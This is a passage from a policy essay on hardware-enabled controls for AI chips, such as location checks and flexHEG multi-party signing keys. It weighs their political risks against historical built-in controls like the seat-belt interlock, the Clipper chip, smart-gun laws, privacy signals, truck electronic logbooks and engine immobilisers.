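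A chip-location system involves the same sort of choice. It could show an exporter only that a chip is inside a permitted region, or it could build a detailed map of a customer's data centres. A law that required only "location verification" would leave that decision to engineers.

Lessig thought that if governments left code alone, companies would write its rules to suit their own interests. His remedy in *The Code Is the Law* (1999) was openness. People who can read code can see what open code does, much as lawyers can read a statute, and companies with closed code could at least publish the rules it applies. Publishing the rules built into AI chips would help too, although buyers may still have no say in later changes to them.

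### Rules that nobody can break

People can break most laws and take the consequences. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for measures that take away this option. He objects that people who cannot do wrong no longer choose to do right, and he thinks a moral community needs its members to make that choice. This objection has some force for ordinary citizens but less for chip resellers, since few people would want to keep smuggling possible just so that resellers can choose not to do it.

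The procedural objections are more relevant here. A police officer can let off a driver who is rushing to hospital, and a prosecutor can drop a case that would be unjust. A device has no such discretion, and it applies its rule even in situations its designers did not foresee.

Jonathan Zittrain, an American legal scholar, worried in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) about "tethered" products, which the maker can alter after selling them. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function on most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes, because the recorders infringed a patent held by its competitor TiVo. The customers had done nothing wrong and had no part in the case. A higher court suspended the order during the appeal. A chip designer that can update its chips after selling them could receive a similar order.

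Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) considers when states should use technology of this sort and when they should limit it. Such technology could prevent test cases, in which someone breaks a doubtful rule and asks a court to overturn it. In the 1880s San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused permits to about 200 Chinese owners but let about 80 non-Chinese owners carry on. One Chinese owner was jailed for working without a permit. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) the US Supreme Court freed him because officials were applying a neutral law in a discriminatory way. If laundry boilers had been built not to light without a permit, he could not have broken the rule, and no one could have brought the case in that form.

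This objection is stronger when a company adds the control on its own initiative than when a statute requires it, because companies can often challenge a statute without breaking it. A neocloud that objected to NVIDIA's monitoring requirement could dispute the contract but would have no law to challenge.

Built-in rules can also obscure who made them. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Saving Governance-by-Design* (2018) that technology designed to regulate people often conceals the aims of the governments and companies behind it. Lee Tien, an American civil liberties lawyer, adds that people work out norms such as privacy by living with new technologies and arguing about them, so a government that shapes the technology can gradually distort the norm as well. If every AI chip reported its location from the start, buyers might never expect anything else.

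### Four questions about an AI chip

The political choices in a chip control include who writes the rule, who holds the signing keys, who can change the rule later and who can contest an error. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to mark a file as authentic. If a chip runs only signed control software, it will accept instructions from whoever has the key, even if a statute gives that authority to someone else.

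The table applies these questions to NVIDIA's attestation service and to a hypothetical US law requiring offline licensing.

| Question | NVIDIA's attestation service | Offline licensing under a US law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | NVIDIA decides which measurements count as a pass | Congress and BIS |
| Who holds the keys? | NVIDIA installs each chip's keys at manufacture | Whoever issues the licences, probably BIS or the chip's designer |
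| Who can change the rule? | NVIDIA, by changing the accepted values | BIS, by changing the terms of the next licence |
| Who can contest an error? | The customer, by complaining to NVIDIA | The chip's owner, if the law provides an appeal |

Automatic enforcement shifts some of the burden of delay from the government to the chips' owner. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses to renew a licence that has 30 days left, and an appeal takes 90 days. If the chips stop when the licence expires, they will stand idle for 60 days even if the owner wins. When officials have to enforce a rule themselves, the chips generally keep running until they act. A false report from a tracker does less damage because it wastes an investigator's time but doesn't stop the chip. Even so, Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, expects that a tracking law would leave law-abiding companies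 spending time and money on false positives.

### One state's power over all buyers

The researcher Jai Vipra makes the critics' case most fully in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. Vipra notes that all the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some stage. The United States already uses this dependence to stop foreign factories from making AI chips for Chinese designers, and it could use the same power to make on-chip controls a condition of export. The US government could then monitor or shut down advanced computing in countries whose citizens cannot vote in American elections.

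Vipra expects the controls to spread beyond their original purpose, which scholars call "function creep". She notes that police departments may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. A government with an off switch for chips could similarly use it against companies or research it found inconvenient. It might also favour some companies over others.

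Vipra also doubts that on-chip controls would help rival states trust one another. Other countries could not rule out that the United States had kept some chips free of monitoring, or had built back doors that only it knew about. (In 2025, China alleged that NVIDIA's chips had back doors.) She argues that states need some trust before they can reach an agreement, and that a device imposed by one side cannot create that trust. She predicts that countries will respond by developing their own chips, which would defeat the purpose of the controls while leaving governments with new surveillance powers.

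The argument about power is convincing, but Washington can already use export controls to block chip sales entirely, and a buyer might prefer a chip with conditions to no chip. On-chip controls add power after the sale. A seller has little control over an ordinary chip once it has arrived, while an owner who needs licence renewals depends on the issuer for as long as the chip is useful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that even American allies might avoid chips with a remote off switch.

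### Sharing the keys

The strongest reply to Vipra is a design that takes control away from any single state. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes chips that would enforce whatever rules several parties had agreed. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor, which checks compliance.
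2. Instructions have to pass through this second processor before the AI chip can run them. It can count the operations in a planned training run, look for a valid licence, or confirm that the run includes a required safety test.
3. If the computation breaks a rule, the processor does not let it through.
4. Sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires around the enclosure, detect tampering. The chip then permanently disables itself, for example by igniting a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. Losing power also sets off the charge, so an attacker cannot simply disconnect the sensors.
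5. New rules arrive as software updates, which the processor accepts only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them.

The memo argues that because the checks take place on the chip, governments could do without central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Gomes describes a later version that could combine results from many chips into a single statement, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about the model. In that version, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules, and outsiders could audit the design. Whether engineers can make the enclosure withstand attack by a determined state is a separate question.

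The fifth step answers Vipra's argument. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and an update needs *k* signatures. Any *k* parties can then impose a rule, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. With five parties and a threshold of three, it takes three to impose a rule and three to block it. With a threshold of five, every party must consent to a rule, so a single party can block an urgent security repair. A higher threshold therefore protects better against abuse but makes mistakes harder to fix.

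Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five parties has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to sign an abusive rule. The risk of the rule being approved would be 10% if one party held the only key, but about 0.9% if three signatures were needed and the parties decided independently. The choice of signatories matters at least as much as the cryptography, because if three of them relied on the same powerful ally for their defence, pressure from that ally could secure all three signatures, and the risk might be close to 10% again.

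FlexHEG therefore makes abuse by one state harder, but it moves the political choice to an earlier stage, when somebody has to choose the signatories, the threshold and the first set of rules. The memo names no signatories. It also excludes the search for factories that make unlocked chips, so human inspectors would still have to do that. The United States could still decide which countries may buy the chips.

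The memo treats "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers" as essential because it lets them update rules without replacing hardware. But the design's flexibility also increases the stakes, because a processor that can enforce almost any rule about computing can also enforce rules that have nothing to do with safety. A chip that could only count operations would go out of date sooner but would be much less open to function creep.

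Self-destruction also rules out any useful appeal, because the most an owner could win is compensation. If tamper sensors went off by mistake in 0.1% of chips each year, a stock of a million chips would lose 1,000. Gomes suggests a gentler penalty, in which chips that miss a scheduled compliance check would lose some capabilities but keep running. An owner who showed that there had been a mistake could have the chip's full capabilities restored.

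Gomes also proposes that no single government, company or regulator should control enforcement. Several parties would have to authorise a shutdown, as with the locks on some nuclear weapons. Independent auditors would have access to a tamper-evident log of every licence and enforcement action, rules would expire unless the parties renewed them, and civil society groups could challenge decisions before a review body. These safeguards are sensible, and nearly all of them are institutions that would make the political choices built into the device more visible by governing how it is used.

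The nuclear comparison brings back Winner's stronger claim. Every version of FlexHEG that binds owners against their will gives some group authority over other people's chips, and that group has to guard its keys closely. On-chip controls therefore seem to suit centralised authority, even if they leave open who exercises it. Shared keys suggest that one state does not have to be in charge.

### Power that institutions hide

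Institutions also conceal political choices. San Francisco's permit law did not mention race, but officials used their discretion under it to discriminate. If Joerges is right about Long Island, an ordinary traffic rule, not the bridges, kept buses off the parkways, and scholars gave the rule far less attention.

Export licensing is not very open either. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether BIS treats similar companies alike. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that other federal agencies face, although companies can appeal within the Commerce Department. So the complaint that built-in controls allow no proper appeal also applies in part to the licensing system they would supplement. BIS can inspect only a few data centres abroad, and it makes the policy choice of which ones to visit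 without a legislative vote.

An agency can also come to serve the industry it regulates, which political scientists call "capture", or a government can use its powers for some other purpose. Gomes describes an August 2025 arrangement in which the United States let NVIDIA and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. This supports Vipra's charge that Washington mixes national security with commercial aims, but officials made the arrangement using ordinary discretion, without any on-chip control.

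A device could make some favouritism harder. If the rule is public and the chip applies it to every owner, an official cannot quietly spare a well-connected company. But whoever holds the keys may be able to issue exemptions, and those could be as secret as a licence. The Supreme Court could recognise the discrimination in San Francisco because it could compare the owners officials had refused with those they had allowed to continue. A log of every chip licence, refusal and exemption would make that comparison easier than it is with export licences today, if a legislature required the key-holders to keep the log and let outsiders read it.

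## Earlier built-in controls: which were adopted and which were rejected

Seat belts are a counterexample to the idea that devices spread more easily than institutional rules. American drivers accepted laws that told them to wear seat belts more readily than a device that made them do so. Congress abolished the device about 14 months after regulators began to require it, while every state except New Hampshire now has a seat-belt law for adults.

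Later built-in controls also had mixed success. They include an encryption chip, a handgun that recognises its owner, a privacy signal in web browsers and a system that stops people copying banknotes. Their success may have depended on how much of a burden users noticed, whether people trusted whoever held the control, and whether the law backed it.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s most American cars had seat belts, but most people didn't wear them. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the US Department of Transportation, cites an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 traffic deaths in 1972. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) preferred air bags, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. When it became clear that air bags would be late, NHTSA required an ignition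 interlock as a stopgap on all 1974-model cars, starting on August 15, 1973.

The interlock let a car start only if the people in front sat down and then pulled out or buckled their belts. It required this order because drivers of earlier cars had silenced a warning buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat.

Car buyers paid for the interlock, and carmakers arguably gained from it. Mother Jones (1977), a magazine hostile to the industry, claimed that it had removed the need for air bags, which would have added perhaps $200 to the cost of each car, according to Time's *SAFETY*. The institutional alternative was a law requiring people to wear seat belts, which no American state had yet passed.

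The interlock increased belt use. In late 1974, Westefeld and Phillips's observers in 19 cities saw 51% of front-seat occupants of 1974 cars wearing at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But the share of people in 1974 cars who wore both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February to 41% in November. A third of drivers said someone had disabled their interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and another 13% said they got around it in other ways, such as buckling the belt behind their backs. About a fifth reported a malfunction, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened.

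Drivers complained to Congress, and the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. President Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, called forced buckling an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He still urged everyone to wear a belt. Unlike some participants in the solution-aversion experiments, he rejected the solution without playing down the problem.

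The same act limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. NHTSA then required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) could find no evidence behind that choice. In a test on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The reminder met less resistance than the interlock, as the theories of policy adoption predict, but it had no detectable effect on belt use.

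### Why seat-belt laws lasted

Belt laws were not popular at first either. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up, by an interlock or by law. In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts. She added that the government might drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989.

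This gave carmakers a strong reason to want belt laws, so they set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now. By the time it closed in 1992, state belt laws covered 93% of the population. The threat of a mandated device had helped spread an institutional rule. But the states had missed Dole's deadline, so Americans ended up with both belt laws and air bags.

Belt use reached 75% in 2002, which the Transportation Research Board attributes largely to the laws and their enforcement. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts the latest figure at 91.3%. In Washington State, use rose from 36% in 1986 to 80% in 1995 under a law that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *2025 Seat Belt Survey Report* (2026). Use rose again in 2002, from 82.6% to 92.6%, when the state let police stop drivers for not wearing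 a belt. The state police also made belts a priority and joined a national publicity campaign that year, so the change in the law may not account for the whole increase.

Belt laws and interlocks both require drivers to wear seat belts. But many states could begin with small fines and weak enforcement, then tighten the law once more people were used to belts. The interlock applied in full from the first day, even to someone who only wanted to let the engine idle. Drivers could also break a belt law occasionally without disconnecting anything.

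Even so, belt laws were not easy to pass. *Paternalism in Historical Context* recounts at least ten attempts by politicians in Britain between 1973 and 1981, and driving without a belt became an offence there only in 1983. The American device proved much less durable than the laws, but it arrived faster because NHTSA had to instruct only the carmakers, while belt laws needed a majority in each state's legislature.

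### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s, AT&T planned to sell a telephone that encrypted calls, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared that criminals would buy it. Police could already get a court order for a wiretap, but the order would be of little use if they couldn't understand what they recorded. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes the principle, known as key escrow. A call worked roughly as follows:

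1. The two phones agree on a secret "session key", which encrypts that call only.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with another key that is unique to the chip, and sends the result at the start of the call.
3. Two government agencies each hold half of the chip's unique key.
4. Investigators with legal authority obtain both halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Police and intelligence agencies stood to gain most. Buyers would pay for the chip as part of the phone, and taxpayers would pay to store the keys. AT&T also stood to gain. According to *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, the FBI's director called AT&T's chief executive, who agreed to use the chip on condition that key escrow became a national standard, with AT&T as the market leader. AT&T's production schedule then left the government no time to build public support.

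The government adopted the Clipper chip as a standard in February 1994 but did not require private buyers to use it, so criminals could choose other encryption. That year the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could also make the chip encrypt calls that the government could not read. The receiving chip checked the encrypted copy of the session key using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random data in its place until some passed. By 1996 the proposal was dead, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which opposed it.

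Accounts differ on why the Clipper chip failed. The EFF emphasises public opposition, while *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that key escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. The industry's argument was strong, since a foreign company had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. But the public and the industry objected at the same time, so it is hard to separate their influence.

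Congress was considering a Digital Telephony Bill at the same time, but the much more public dispute over Clipper overshadowed that debate, according to course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). The bill became law in October 1994. It required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and it authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes.

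Both measures built surveillance into telephones, but only Clipper gave the government a store of everyone's keys. This suggests trust in the key-holder mattered. However, the bill also had legal force and public money, and customers didn't have to buy anything.

### New Jersey's handgun law

A "personalised" handgun fires only for an authorised user, identified by something such as a fingerprint or a radio tag in a ring. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law encouraging manufacturers to develop such guns, mainly to protect families and children. The state already had institutional rules with the same aim. Dealers had to supply a lock or a locked case with each handgun, and parents could be legally responsible if a child got a loaded gun.

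The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* created an unusual trigger:

1. A manufacturer delivers one production model to a dealer in any American state.
2. New Jersey's attorney general declares that personalised handguns are available.
3. About two years later, the attorney general tells the state police to draw up a list of approved models, which they have six months to do.
4. About six months after that, New Jersey dealers may sell only personalised handguns and antiques.

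One delivery to a shop in Texas could therefore have ended most ordinary handgun sales in New Jersey about three years later. Gun buyers would have paid the higher prices, and manufacturers might have had to pay for the state's tests. The first company with an approved gun would have gained a captive market. The law exempted handguns for the police and the armed forces, which is unlikely to have reassured buyers that the approved guns were reliable.

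Opponents could block the law by preventing the sale of the first gun. WPG Talk Radio's *Four New NJ Gun Laws, Including Revamped Push for ‘Smart Guns’* reported that the law had led to threatened boycotts of manufacturers. One candidate, the Armatix iP1, worked only near a matching wristwatch. In 2014 the attorney general ruled that it did not qualify because anyone could fire it while the watch was in range, according to NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The sales restriction never took effect.

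In 2019 New Jersey repealed the restriction. The new law instead requires dealers to offer at least one personalised handgun alongside ordinary ones, once a state commission has approved a model. Manufacturers can still avoid triggering this requirement by not submitting their guns for approval. Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre-orders* reported in 2023 that the head of Biofire, which makes a gun with fingerprint and face recognition, would not submit it to New Jersey.

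Three personalised handguns, all from small companies, were on sale in the United States by June 2026, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026). The board had seen little progress while New Jersey's original law was in force, and it sees this timing as evidence for Biofire's claim that mandates hold the technology back.

The timing is weak evidence by itself, because fingerprint and face sensors also improved over those years. Gun owners had also boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, before New Jersey passed its law, after the company agreed with the Clinton administration to develop personalised guns, among other measures. Biofire's gun costs at least $1,499, and some of the board's members doubted that an electronic gun would work when its owner needed it. The law probably delayed personalised handguns, but they might have sold poorly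 even without it.

Legislators could easily repeat the mistake with AI. A law that required chip designers to add a security feature "as soon as it is feasible" would give any designer that disliked the feature a reason not to make it feasible. A fixed deadline would avoid this problem, but it could force companies to install something that doesn't work.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

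Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short message to each request for a web page, asking the site not to track the user. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and most major browsers offered it within a few years. The main institutional alternative was a national privacy law, which Congress did not pass.

The setting cost users nothing, but websites and advertisers that obeyed it stood to lose income, and no law required them to. Most ignored it. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups also failed to agree on what counted as "tracking", and the group writing a standard closed in 2019 without finishing it.

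Global Privacy Control sends a very similar message, but California law requires a business that receives it to treat it as a request not to sell or share that person's data. Mondaq's *Show Me That You've Opted Me Out* lists 11 states that require businesses to honour such signals, including Texas, Colorado and New Jersey. Regulators have also enforced these rules. Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025) describes a joint investigation by several states and a record settlement with the health publisher Healthline Media, both part of a crackdown on opt-out tools that did not work.

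California has since extended the duty to browsers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill in 2024 but signed a similar one, the Opt Me Out Act, in October 2025. The act requires every browser to include an opt-out signal by January 1, 2027. Browser makers must explain what the signal does but are not liable if a website ignores it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Opt Me Out Act introducing opt-out preference signal in browsers*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the state's privacy agency voted in August 2026 to go ahead with formal rules on these signals.

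As of December 2026, adoption is well ahead of deployment. *The New Browser Setting That Could Quietly Dismantle Your Marketing Data* (2026), from Cookiebot, which sells consent software, reported in April that Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo had the signal built in, while Chrome and Edge users had to install an extension. The signal affected a relatively small share of web traffic. None of these figures shows whether companies now sell much less personal data.

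This pair comes closest of all the cases to a controlled comparison, because the law changed while the technology hardly did. The law threatened penalties and also defined what the signal asked for, which Do Not Track's supporters and opponents had never managed to do. The signal spares people from opting out on each website separately, but websites could ignore it if the law didn't require them to comply.

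### A control that few people noticed

Scanners and colour printers made it much easier for amateurs to copy banknotes. Counterfeiting was already illegal, but police can generally act only after someone has made a forgery. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised work on a technical deterrent. This work produced the Counterfeit Deterrence System in 2004. Designers hide a digital watermark in a banknote's artwork, and a copier or image-editing program that detects it stops the job and alerts the user.

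Central banks developed the system, and the manufacturers that adopted it presumably paid to build it into their products. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) says that several leading hardware and software companies adopted it voluntarily. It also says that the technology cannot track what people do with their computers and that users will not notice any difference in performance. The central banks also offer approved images to people with a lawful reason to reproduce a note.

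The group behind the system has grown from 27 central banks and note printers to 36, and Currency News reports that the watermark contract runs to the end of 2029. This is good evidence that central banks adopted the system and kept it, but it doesn't show how much counterfeiting the system has prevented.

The features that made the system easy to introduce, including its low profile, also worry critics of hidden politics. Adobe faced controversy after it emerged that the company had quietly put the check into Photoshop, according to *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group*, an encyclopaedia entry. Few people would defend counterfeiting, but a group of central banks and companies had decided, without much public debate, what everyone else's software would block people from copying.

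### Testing the three explanations

| Control | Burden users notice | Who holds the control | Legal force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | High | Nobody outside the car | Federal mandate | Congress abolished it in 1974 |
| Clipper chip | Low | The US government holds the keys | None for private buyers | Dead by 1996 |
| Personalised handguns | High | The owner | Conditional state mandate | The mandate never took effect |
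| Do Not Track | Almost none | Each website decides whether to obey | None | Most websites ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Almost none | Each website has to obey | State laws with penalties | Binding in at least 11 states |
| Banknote detection | Very low | Central banks and manufacturers | None needed | In use since 2004 |

The burden on users explains the rejection of the interlock well and may explain some of the resistance to personalised guns. It doesn't explain the rejection of Clipper or Do Not Track. A call on a Clipper phone would have felt like any other encrypted call, and hardly anyone would have noticed Do Not Track. A low burden seems to help a control survive but is not enough to get it adopted.

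Trust explains the Clipper case better than it explains any other. It explains little about the interlock, because no outsider could operate the device or learn anything from it. Its role is less clear for personalised guns, because the owner controls the gun but many gun owners distrusted the legislators who wanted to make such guns compulsory.

Legal backing explains why one browser signal was adopted and the other was not. But banknote detection spread without legal backing, the interlock failed despite having it, and New Jersey's mandate probably slowed the product it was meant to promote. The law seems most useful when complying would lose companies money and they cannot easily avoid the law. Websites were in this position, but copier makers had little to lose because few honest customers want to copy banknotes.

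A fourth explanation is that a control fails when the people who lose from it can easily block it. This fits all the cases a little better. Drivers could unplug the interlock and write to Congress. Phone buyers could choose phones without Clipper, gun companies could decline to sell the first personalised gun, and websites could ignore Do Not Track, though California removed that last option. Banknote detection mainly hurts counterfeiters, who have no lobby to oppose it.

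This explanation is somewhat suspect, however, because it is based on the same six controls it explains. Almost any sensible theory with two or three parts could be made to fit so few cases.

The selection is also biased. Nearly all the cases are American, and they are well known largely because people fought over them. A control that nobody opposes produces few hearings, lawsuits or newspaper articles. Engine immobilisers, which stop a thief from starting a car without its key, and electronic driving logs in lorries are far more common than personalised guns but much less famous. The cases therefore can't show what share of built-in controls succeed, and they probably make such controls look less acceptable than they are.

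They are still enough to show that a device doesn't reliably avoid the politics of an institutional rule. Devices may be quicker to introduce than laws but no easier to keep. Weinberg's argument about the number of decisions explains how the interlock could reach every new car so quickly, but each driver could still decide to disconnect it.

A location check on AI chips resembles Clipper more than the interlock. The pings would barely affect a data centre's operations, but its foreign owners would have to trust an American company or government with the results. Making the control unable to do anything beyond its stated job, as with banknote detection, might reduce this problem. For example, the check could reveal only whether a chip is inside a permitted region.

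## What mandated devices did once installed: measured effects

Congress abolished the seat-belt interlock even though it had raised belt use, so a device's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Other devices stayed in place long enough for researchers to compare people who had them with people who didn't. Most did the narrow job they were designed for, but that did not always solve the underlying problem. Immobilisers cut car theft in the Netherlands, while electronic logbooks apparently did not reduce American truck crashes.

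### Electronic logbooks in American trucks

American truck drivers can work for up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them, and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). It cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes involve a tired driver. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On December 18, 2017, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) began requiring nearly all of them to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which records driving time automatically, though roadside inspectors still check the log.

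This is probably the closest parallel to on-chip metering, because the legal limits and the inspectors stayed the same while a device's readings replaced self-reported figures.

The Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. An earlier government study gave some support for optimism. Trucks with electronic recorders had an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without them and a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. But the trucks came from only 11 carriers, most of them larger companies, and the mandate would mainly affect small ones. The study also couldn't show what would happen when reluctant drivers had to use the device.

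Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the mandate itself in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their comparison group was eight of the largest carriers, which had installed ELDs years earlier and so had little to change (University of Arkansas, *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*).

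The researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*. They compared the change among carriers that the mandate affected with the change among carriers that it barely affected, and took the gap between the two as the estimated effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the device the effects of everything else that changed in those months, including the amount of freight on the roads.

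*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' article in the trade publication MHL News, gives figures for unsafe driving violations, such as speeding or following too closely, in roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

1. Independent owner-operators committed 248 of these violations a week before the mandate and 356 after it, a rise of 43%.
2. Violations by large carriers rose by 6.5%. The mandate hardly affected these carriers, so this stands in for whatever else was changing.
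3. If owner-operators had followed the same trend, they would have committed about 264 violations a week (248 × 1.065).
4. They committed 92 more than that, which puts them about 35% above the expected number.

The published study estimates a smaller rise of 26% for carriers with a single truck. Both figures depend on the assumption that small and large carriers would have followed the same trend without the mandate. That could be wrong if, for example, small carriers took on more of the extra freight in 2018. The researchers' conclusions did not change when they adjusted for freight volume and the numbers of registered carriers and inspections. This makes the result more credible, but other differences between a one-truck business and a company with thousands of trucks could still have affected it.

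The mandate clearly improved drivers' compliance with limits on their hours. Before it, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators. This fell to 8.0% in the first months, when enforcement was light, and to 6.0% after April 1, 2018, when penalties for driving without an electronic logging device increased. Across all carriers, the rate fell from 6% to 3.8% and then to 2.5%, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. Tougher enforcement therefore added substantially to the device's effect. The researchers suspect that violations levelled off because inspections are rare enough for some drivers to take the risk.

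FMCSA's figures also show better compliance with hours rules. The share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.3% in December 2017 to 0.57% in June 2019, but there was no matching drop in false logs, according to an agency official cited by Heavy Duty Trucking.

Crashes did not fall as the government had predicted. They rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, by 9% among carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. Large carriers had a slight drop that was not statistically significant. Scott and his colleagues conclude only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms, and may have increased. Their caution seems right, since the data end less than nine months after the mandate began. But a benefit as large as the government predicted should have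 started to show among the carriers whose compliance improved most.

The likely explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, so those who can no longer work illegal extra hours can recover some of the lost income by driving faster. The researchers use the term "offense displacement" for this shift, in which people commit fewer of the offenses that a device monitors and more of those it doesn't. Although the ELD measured hours accurately, the shift may have made driving less safe overall, because research links fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

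On-chip metering could have a similar problem, because the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold could try to make the model more capable in other ways, such as letting it compute for longer on each question.

### When the logbooks themselves became unreliable

Fraud has since made ELDs less effective even at their narrow job. Manufacturers originally certified their own devices and then registered them with FMCSA. Lockridge's *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (2026) reports that the agency revoked 133 of them in November 2026, the most it had ever removed at one time. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives a lower count. Garner-Bunch's *Cracking down on fraud* (2026) describes the removals as part of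 an effort against fraud. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, wants the government to rethink how it approves ELDs.

*The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) cites researchers who say that dozens of registered ELDs may run on the same software. Removing a device from the register may therefore not remove the fault, because a carrier could replace it with a device that has the same weakness under another name. Even with hundreds of products on the register, the risk that they all fail together depends on how many independent designs are behind them.

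Tampering also seems to be a warning sign. Carriers that inspectors had cited for it had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than others, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). Inspectors also ordered their drivers off the road about twice as often (7.31% versus 3.42%). Tampering may not cause the crashes, since a company that tampers with its logs may also neglect its brakes, but the correlation still gives inspectors a useful reason to look at those companies first.

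### Engine immobilisers

The strongest evidence for a mandated device comes from car theft. An electronic engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so thieves can't start the engine by connecting wires. The driver does nothing extra. A 1995 European Union rule made the device compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998.

The mandate raised the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. Twenty years after immobilisers came on the market, almost 90% of all cars on Dutch roads had one, compared with about a third in the United States, which had not required them in every new car.

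van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used records of Dutch car thefts from 1995 to 2008. They followed 24 models that manufacturers sold both with and without the device. Because different models received it in different years, the researchers could separate its effect from the age of the car, its year of manufacture and national trends in theft. The later journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who turned to other cars.

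The 2013 paper gives more detail on the switch to other cars. Thefts of protected cars fell by about 37% from the earlier level, while thefts of unprotected cars rose by about 30%, though the true rise could be anything from almost zero to about two-thirds. The paper itself reports a 46% fall after displacement and a 26% rise, because it models the logarithm of the theft rate and treats the results as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact conversions are e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63 and e^0.26 ≈ 1.30.

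These estimates imply that the overall benefit depends heavily on how many cars have the device. If half of them did, thefts would be 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1.30 ≈ 0.96 of their earlier level, a fall of only 4%. If 90% did, thefts would fall by about 30%. The calculation is rough, because the theft rate for unprotected cars would probably change as they became scarcer. But it suggests that the 40% figure applies better to a country where nearly every car has an immobiliser than to the first years of a mandate. A location check that covered only new AI chips could similarly push smugglers towards older ones.

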